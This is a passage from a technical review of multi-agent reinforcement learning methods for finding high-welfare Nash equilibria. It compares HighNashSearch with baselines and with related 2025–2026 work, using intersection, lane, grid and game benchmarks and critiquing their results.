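The coalition in the product game tries only to keep the deviator's score low, regardless of its members' own scores. Suppose green can stop black only by crashing into it. This would punish black, because black's specification forbids collisions, but green's does too. Once black has deviated, green might do better by braking and still crossing later. Game theorists would call green's threat non-credible. HighNashSearch doesn't check for subgame perfection, a stricter standard that requires the agents' behavior to be an equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which someone has deviated.

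If one company programs all the cars and nobody can change the software, the threat is credible enough, since the cars will carry it out even when doing so leaves them worse off. But the equilibrium condition was meant for cars with separate owners, and an owner who can reprogram a car to deviate can also remove its punishment strategies. This seems like the most serious objection to the method, at least when agents have something to lose by punishing, which they don't if they have already failed.

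The check also covers only one deviator at a time. If green and orange deviate together, the combined policy treats one of them as the deviator, and the punishment depends on the other's help. A joint policy can pass even if two agents could both do much better by changing their policies together. Ruling this out would mean checking every group of agents, and often no policy passes all those checks.

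Eduardo Garrido-Merchán's monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) raises a more general doubt. It lists the Nash equilibrium among the inadequate targets for learning when agents' interests are neither identical nor exactly opposed. It recommends coarse correlated equilibria as the default, in which agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, much as drivers do with a traffic light. These are easier to compute in one-step games, but in games with many steps, the efficient learning methods need policies that change over time, and the agents need the shared signal when they act. HighNashSearch avoids part of the difficulty because it only tests candidates instead of solving for an equilibrium from scratch. Each test is a zero-sum game that it can solve in time polynomial in the size of the product game, but the search may not find an equilibrium.

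Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, object that work on Nash equilibria, including the 2022 paper, proceeds "without considering arbitrary or irrational opponent strategies". This is partly unfair, since the deviation score covers every possible policy of a single deviator, including irrational ones. But the score limits only the deviator's gain and doesn't measure the others' losses. A black car that drives at random may gain nothing and still make the blue car fail, and the punishments may make things worse for everyone.

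SLICR trains agents to adapt to their opponents. Its specifications use strategy logic, which can express "for every strategy of the opponent, there is a strategy for us that works". In the paper's example, a ship has to reach a port without meeting a pirate. No single route is safe, because the pirate could wait on it, but whatever strategy the pirate uses, there is a route that avoids the pirate. The ship can't see the pirate, so SLICR trains a neural network to infer the kind of opponent from the ship's own observations and actions.

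Adapting to opponents can help a lot. In a simulated football task, the adaptive version scored 47 goals in 100 episodes against opponents it had trained with and 37 against new ones. A version that learned one fixed strategy for all opponents scored 12 and 14, respectively.

SLICR handles irrational opponents in a more limited way than the objection suggests. Rafieioskouei and colleagues define an irrational strategy as one that picks actions uniformly at random, whatever it observes. Before the main training, they train a classifier, which they call a shield, to recognize such opponents, and then exclude episodes with them from training. This keeps random behavior from disrupting training, but the agent doesn't learn to play against it. Although the formula covers every strategy, the training objective is an average over a set of opponents, so an agent can do well on average and still lose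 badly to one of them.

SLICR works when agents see only part of the environment, and in much larger environments than HighNashSearch can handle, but it drops the check on each returned policy. Its main theorem is that a policy which maximizes the training objective also maximizes the average probability of satisfying the specification. This requires, among other things, that the network's summary of the opponent lose no information, which the researchers concede may be hard to achieve when agents see only part of the environment. The theorem doesn't give the number of samples training needs or guarantee that training will find the maximum. It also doesn't show whether the opponents, or the trained agents themselves, would gain by deviating.

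## Three test environments: what was measured and what the search missed

The experiments used far fewer samples than the proof requires, so the evidence for HighNashSearch comes mostly from its test results. Jothimurugan and colleagues ran it on sixteen tasks in three small environments: the road intersection, a single lane where agents race or wait for each other, and a four-by-four grid.

They ran each algorithm ten times per task, with a limit of 24 hours per run, and measured two things. One was the welfare of the joint policy. The other was the smallest ε for which the policy would count as an ε-Nash equilibrium, which is the most that any one agent could gain by deviating:

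ε_min(π) = maxᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of Jᵢ(π₋ᵢ, πᵢ′) − Jᵢ(π) ]

To estimate how much an agent could gain by deviating, Bansal and co-authors froze all the other agents, used Q-learning to train that agent to do as well as it could, and repeated this for every agent. The estimate has the advantage of not depending on the algorithm's own equilibrium check. But if Q-learning misses a profitable deviation, the policy looks more stable than it is.

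### The two baselines

Nash value iteration (NVI) estimates the transition probabilities the same way HighNashSearch does, adds a reward machine for each agent, and works backward from the last time step. At every state, it treats the current step as a one-shot game in which the payoff of a joint action is the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. It solves that game with Gambit, a game theory library. If there are several equilibria, NVI picks the one with the highest welfare and passes its value back to the previous step. With enough samples, NVI has much the same guarantee as HighNashSearch.

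Multi-agent Q-learning with reward machines (MAQRM) is adapted from a method for teams, which splits a shared task into one task per agent and then trains the agents in parallel. Here each agent already has its own task, so Jothimurugan and colleagues used only the parallel training. Each agent keeps its own table of action values and updates it from its own reward, treating the other agents as part of the environment. Because the other agents are also learning, that environment keeps changing, and the agents are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

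All three algorithms got similar numbers of samples. In the single lane, the NVI baseline got 5 million steps and the MAQRM baseline got 4 million, compared with 3.0 to 3.7 million for HighNashSearch.

### Results at the intersection

The five intersection tasks were:

1. Two cars from the north and one from the east, where each side wants to cross before the other.
2. The four cars from the running example, except that blue no longer has to stay a car length ahead of green and orange.
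3. The four cars with their original specifications.
4. Three cars whose goals fit together if they cross in the right order.
5. Two cars from the north and three from the east, where each side again wants to cross before the other.

Each cell gives the average welfare, followed by the average ε_min:

| Task | Cars | HighNashSearch | NVI | MAQRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.00 | 0.18 / 0.51 |
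| 2 | 4 | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.20 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.49 / 0.00 | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.11 / 0.22 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.23 / 0.39 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.58 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.01 | no run finished |

In task 1, a welfare of 0.33 is probably the best a stable plan can do, because the car from the east starts one move closer to the crossing and can usually get across before the other two arrive. In task 5, welfare can't exceed 0.60, which requires all three cars from the east to succeed, and HighNashSearch came close to that limit. In tasks 2 and 5, NVI found policies that were almost as stable as HighNashSearch's, but hardly any car succeeded under them.

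On Task 4, NVI achieved a higher welfare than HighNashSearch, 0.98 against 0.90. The HighNashSearch runs varied a lot (the standard deviation was 0.15), which suggests that a few of them ended with a plan in which one car failed. However, only four of the ten NVI runs finished within 24 hours, while HighNashSearch finished every run on all sixteen tasks.

### Does NVI keep up when everyone can succeed?

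Jothimurugan and colleagues conclude that NVI reaches similar welfare when all agents can achieve their goals, and falls behind in many cases where only some can. Their own results support the second half better than the first. In eleven of the sixteen tasks, all agents can succeed. NVI matched or beat HighNashSearch on eight of those and did far worse on the other three, which are lane tasks 5 and 6 and grid task 5. These are selected results from the two environments:

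| Task | HighNashSearch | NVI | MAQRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 1: all three agents reach the end | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.01 |
| Lane 4: agents 0 and 1 compete to arrive first, agent 2 just has to arrive | 0.67 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| Lane 5: agent 0 is first to the midpoint, agent 1 reaches the end before agent 0, all arrive | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.47 |
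| Lane 6: as lane 5, but agent 2 also arrives before agent 0 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Grid 1: two agents swap corners | 0.95 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | timeout |
| Grid 4: visit a free corner, cross to the opposite corner, swap | 0.94 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.00 | timeout |
| Grid 5: as grid 4, then swap again | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.13 / 0.00 | timeout |

NVI's welfare barely varied between runs, so bad luck doesn't explain its three failures. In lane task 6, which HighNashSearch solved completely, NVI's welfare was 0.00 every time. All three tasks require agents to coordinate over several stages, so "cooperative" seems to be the wrong label for what sets them apart.

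The zero for lane task 4 in the HighNashSearch column is puzzling. Agents 0 and 1 start level, and each move fails 5% of the time. If the plan is for agent 1 to give way, agent 1 could run anyway and win if agent 0 slips. On a track two steps long, it would arrive strictly first about 9% of the time, and on a longer track more often. Agent 0 can only respond by running as well. A gain of 0.09 exceeds the tolerance of 0.06, so the equilibrium check should reject such a plan. Perhaps the plans HighNashSearch returned let agent 1 win whenever agent 0 slipped, which would also give a welfare of 0.67. Otherwise, both the check and the Q-learning estimate missed a deviation.

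### How the best choice at each step can go wrong

NVI always picks the best equilibrium for the step it is working on. It can therefore miss plans with higher welfare, because it discards threats that could keep agents from deviating from those plans.

In a hypothetical example, two warehouse robots need to go through a door. Robot 1 reaches it first and can hold it open for robot 2, which delays robot 1. Later they have to pass each other in a corridor. They can both keep right or both keep left, though keeping left is slower. If either robot switched sides alone, they would collide, so both ways of passing are equilibria.

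| At the door | In the corridor | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 holds it | right | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Robot 1 lets go | right | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Robot 1 lets go | left | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

In the best stable plan, robot 1 holds the door and both robots keep right, but they keep left if robot 1 lets go. Robot 1 holds the door because that gives it 0.80 rather than 0.60.

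NVI can't find this plan because it works backward. It chooses an action for the corridor before it reaches the door, and it always chooses "right", whatever happened earlier, because that has the higher welfare. Robot 1 then gains 0.10 by letting go of the door, and welfare drops to 0.70. In a longer task, the same thing can happen at many steps. HighNashSearch avoids this by fixing the whole plan first and then adding punishments that depend on who deviated.

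Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that NVI's greedy choice may not maximize welfare. They don't analyze why NVI failed on particular tasks, so lost threats are only one possible cause.

### The equilibrium with three cars

HighNashSearch can also miss equilibria, and the researchers describe one example. In intersection task 2, the blue car no longer has to keep its distance from green and orange. It could therefore stop in the middle of the crossing, wait for the two cars behind it to catch up, and then drive on, leaving no gap for the black car. This plan would be an equilibrium in which three cars succeed, for a welfare of about 0.75.

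Nothing in the search phase favors this plan. Blue's abstract graph has no subgoal for waiting, and because the black car is parked during training, driving straight through works just as well. The equilibrium check later rejects the plan to drive straight through because of the gap. The check can add punishments for use after a deviation, but it can't make blue wait before one.

According to Jothimurugan and colleagues, the search therefore ends with a solution in which only two cars succeed. That can't be true of every run, because two successful cars give a welfare of at most 0.50 and the reported average is 0.55. If eight runs had a welfare of 0.50 and two had 0.75, the average would be 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.10, as reported. The ε_min figures (an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02) fit the same split if black could gain 0.05 in those two runs and nothing in the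 others, and 0.05 is about what black would get from slipping in when another car's move fails. Other mixtures are possible, but it looks as though training sometimes found the three-car plan by accident. Blue loses little by waiting when green and orange are going to finish last anyway.

Jothimurugan and colleagues reply that future work can modify the parts of their "enumerate-and-verify framework". This is plausible because the equilibrium check works on any deterministic policy with finite memory, so a better way of finding candidates would leave the soundness argument intact. For example, the search could train the active cars against a black car that pursues its own goal, which would give the blue car a reason to close the gap. But the researchers didn't test any replacement, and a new search would also miss some equilibria.

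### How small the tests were

The largest test, intersection task 5, had five cars. From their starting positions, the cars can reach at most 720 combinations of positions, but HighNashSearch needed 62 million simulation steps. It used up to 23 million of them to estimate the transition probabilities, taking 1,000 samples of each of the 32 joint actions in each state. Each additional car doubles the number of joint actions and multiplies the number of position combinations.

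The grid has only sixteen cells and two agents, yet the longest task there took an average of 87 million steps. The averages for the four shorter tasks were 19, 30, 48 and 66 million, so each extra stage added roughly the same number of steps, which is encouraging. None of the tests combined long specifications with many agents, where the number of candidate policies grows very rapidly.

The experiments are good evidence that the method works on small problems where agents get in each other's way, and that it often finds much better equilibria than NVI. They give almost no evidence of how it would perform at a real intersection, where positions are continuous and there may be twenty cars.

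### Larger games with a weaker check

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, study a related problem in larger games. Each agent has a formula in a temporal logic over finite runs and a threshold, such as satisfying the formula at least 80% of the time. The paper seeks an equilibrium in which one designated agent meets its threshold, rather than one that maximizes welfare. The other agents pursue their own goals but may miss their thresholds.

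Their method is model-free, meaning it doesn't estimate transition probabilities. It turns each formula into an automaton, rewards an agent at the end of a successful run, and trains the agents with standard learning algorithms, most of which use neural networks. Because these rewards are rare, some versions also learn from recorded runs replayed as though the agent had been at a different stage of its task. To test stability, the researchers train each agent a little longer while the others stay frozen, then add up the agents' gains. If the total exceeds 0.05, they train the whole group further.

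They tried this on eight games with two to four players and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The headline results are strong: in six games, the success rate of the selected agent was above 0.9. But the researchers selected the agent with the highest success rate in each game, and the other players often did badly. In this selection of five games, the averages are calculated from the individual rates:

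| Game | Success rates (thresholds in brackets) | Average | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, two players | 0.979 (0.1), 0.020 (0.75) | 0.50 | 0.000 |
| Coins | 0.507 (0.4), 0.503 (0.4) | 0.51 | 0.044 |
| Stag hunt | 1.000 (0.9), 1.000 (0.9) | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Commons harvest | 0.817 (0.8), 0.608 (0.7), 0.001 (0.3), 0.005 (0.2) | 0.36 | 0.206 |
| Territory | 0.923 (0.25), 0.054 (0.2) | 0.49 | 0.031 |

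All players reliably met their thresholds only in coins and the stag hunt. Some of the low rates elsewhere are unavoidable, because in pursuit and territory one player's success is the other's failure. The harvest result is more disappointing, since the four players' goals don't conflict.

The stability scores are weak evidence. Adalat and colleagues say that small scores don't establish stability, and in several games they estimated the gains from only 32 episodes. The search can also miss large gains. In a version of pursuit where a guard tries to catch an intruder, they calculate that whatever strategy the intruder uses, the guard has a response that succeeds at least about 13% of the time. The trained guard succeeded 0% of the time, so it could have gained about 0.13 by deviating, well above the tolerance of 0.05. The search missed this deviation, and the reported stability score was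 0.000.

Adalat and colleagues mention the 2022 method in one sentence, as a "bespoke enumerate-and-verify procedure" designed only for high-welfare equilibria. They didn't run it for comparison. It probably couldn't have handled most of their games, since tabular Nash Q-learning, the only method they tested that solves for an equilibrium at every step, timed out after 96 hours on every game except the stag hunt. For now, there seems to be a trade-off between HighNashSearch, which has a serious equilibrium check but only works in tiny environments, and the newer method, which handles bigger ones but gives little evidence that the result is stable.

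### When the rules are known

If a game's rules are known and involve no chance, an algorithm can in principle determine whether a better equilibrium exists. Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, studies whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium in which at least a given number of agents win. The agents can't randomize, and runs go on forever.

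For agents that have to reach a target or avoid a danger, the question is NP-complete. Bhaduri proves NP-hardness for targets by encoding a logic puzzle as a game. One agent always wins, and the path it chooses sets each variable to true or false. Every other agent represents one clause and wins if the path makes that clause true. An equilibrium in which every agent wins exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

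Adding the welfare condition makes the problem no harder than deciding whether an equilibrium exists within given limits on each agent's payoff, which is also NP-complete for these goals. HighNashSearch can't decide whether such an equilibrium exists, but the hardness result is a reason to be lenient about the equilibria it misses, since any method that searches only a limited set of candidates will miss some.

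### What the four authors did next

The group's 2025 tutorial doesn't cover the multi-agent method. Jothimurugan, who had by then moved to the investment firm Two Sigma, and colleagues discuss only single agents, use DiRL as their detailed example of an algorithm, and don't cite the 2022 paper. A short tutorial has to leave things out, so the omission is only a hint that the equilibrium work had become a minor part of the group's research.

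Bansal continued to work on systems with several agents, publishing *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals* with Senthil Rajasekaran and Moshe Vardi in 2023. "Satisficing" means that an agent accepts a result that is good enough. Adalat and colleagues suggest a joint objective of this kind as a possible extension of their method.
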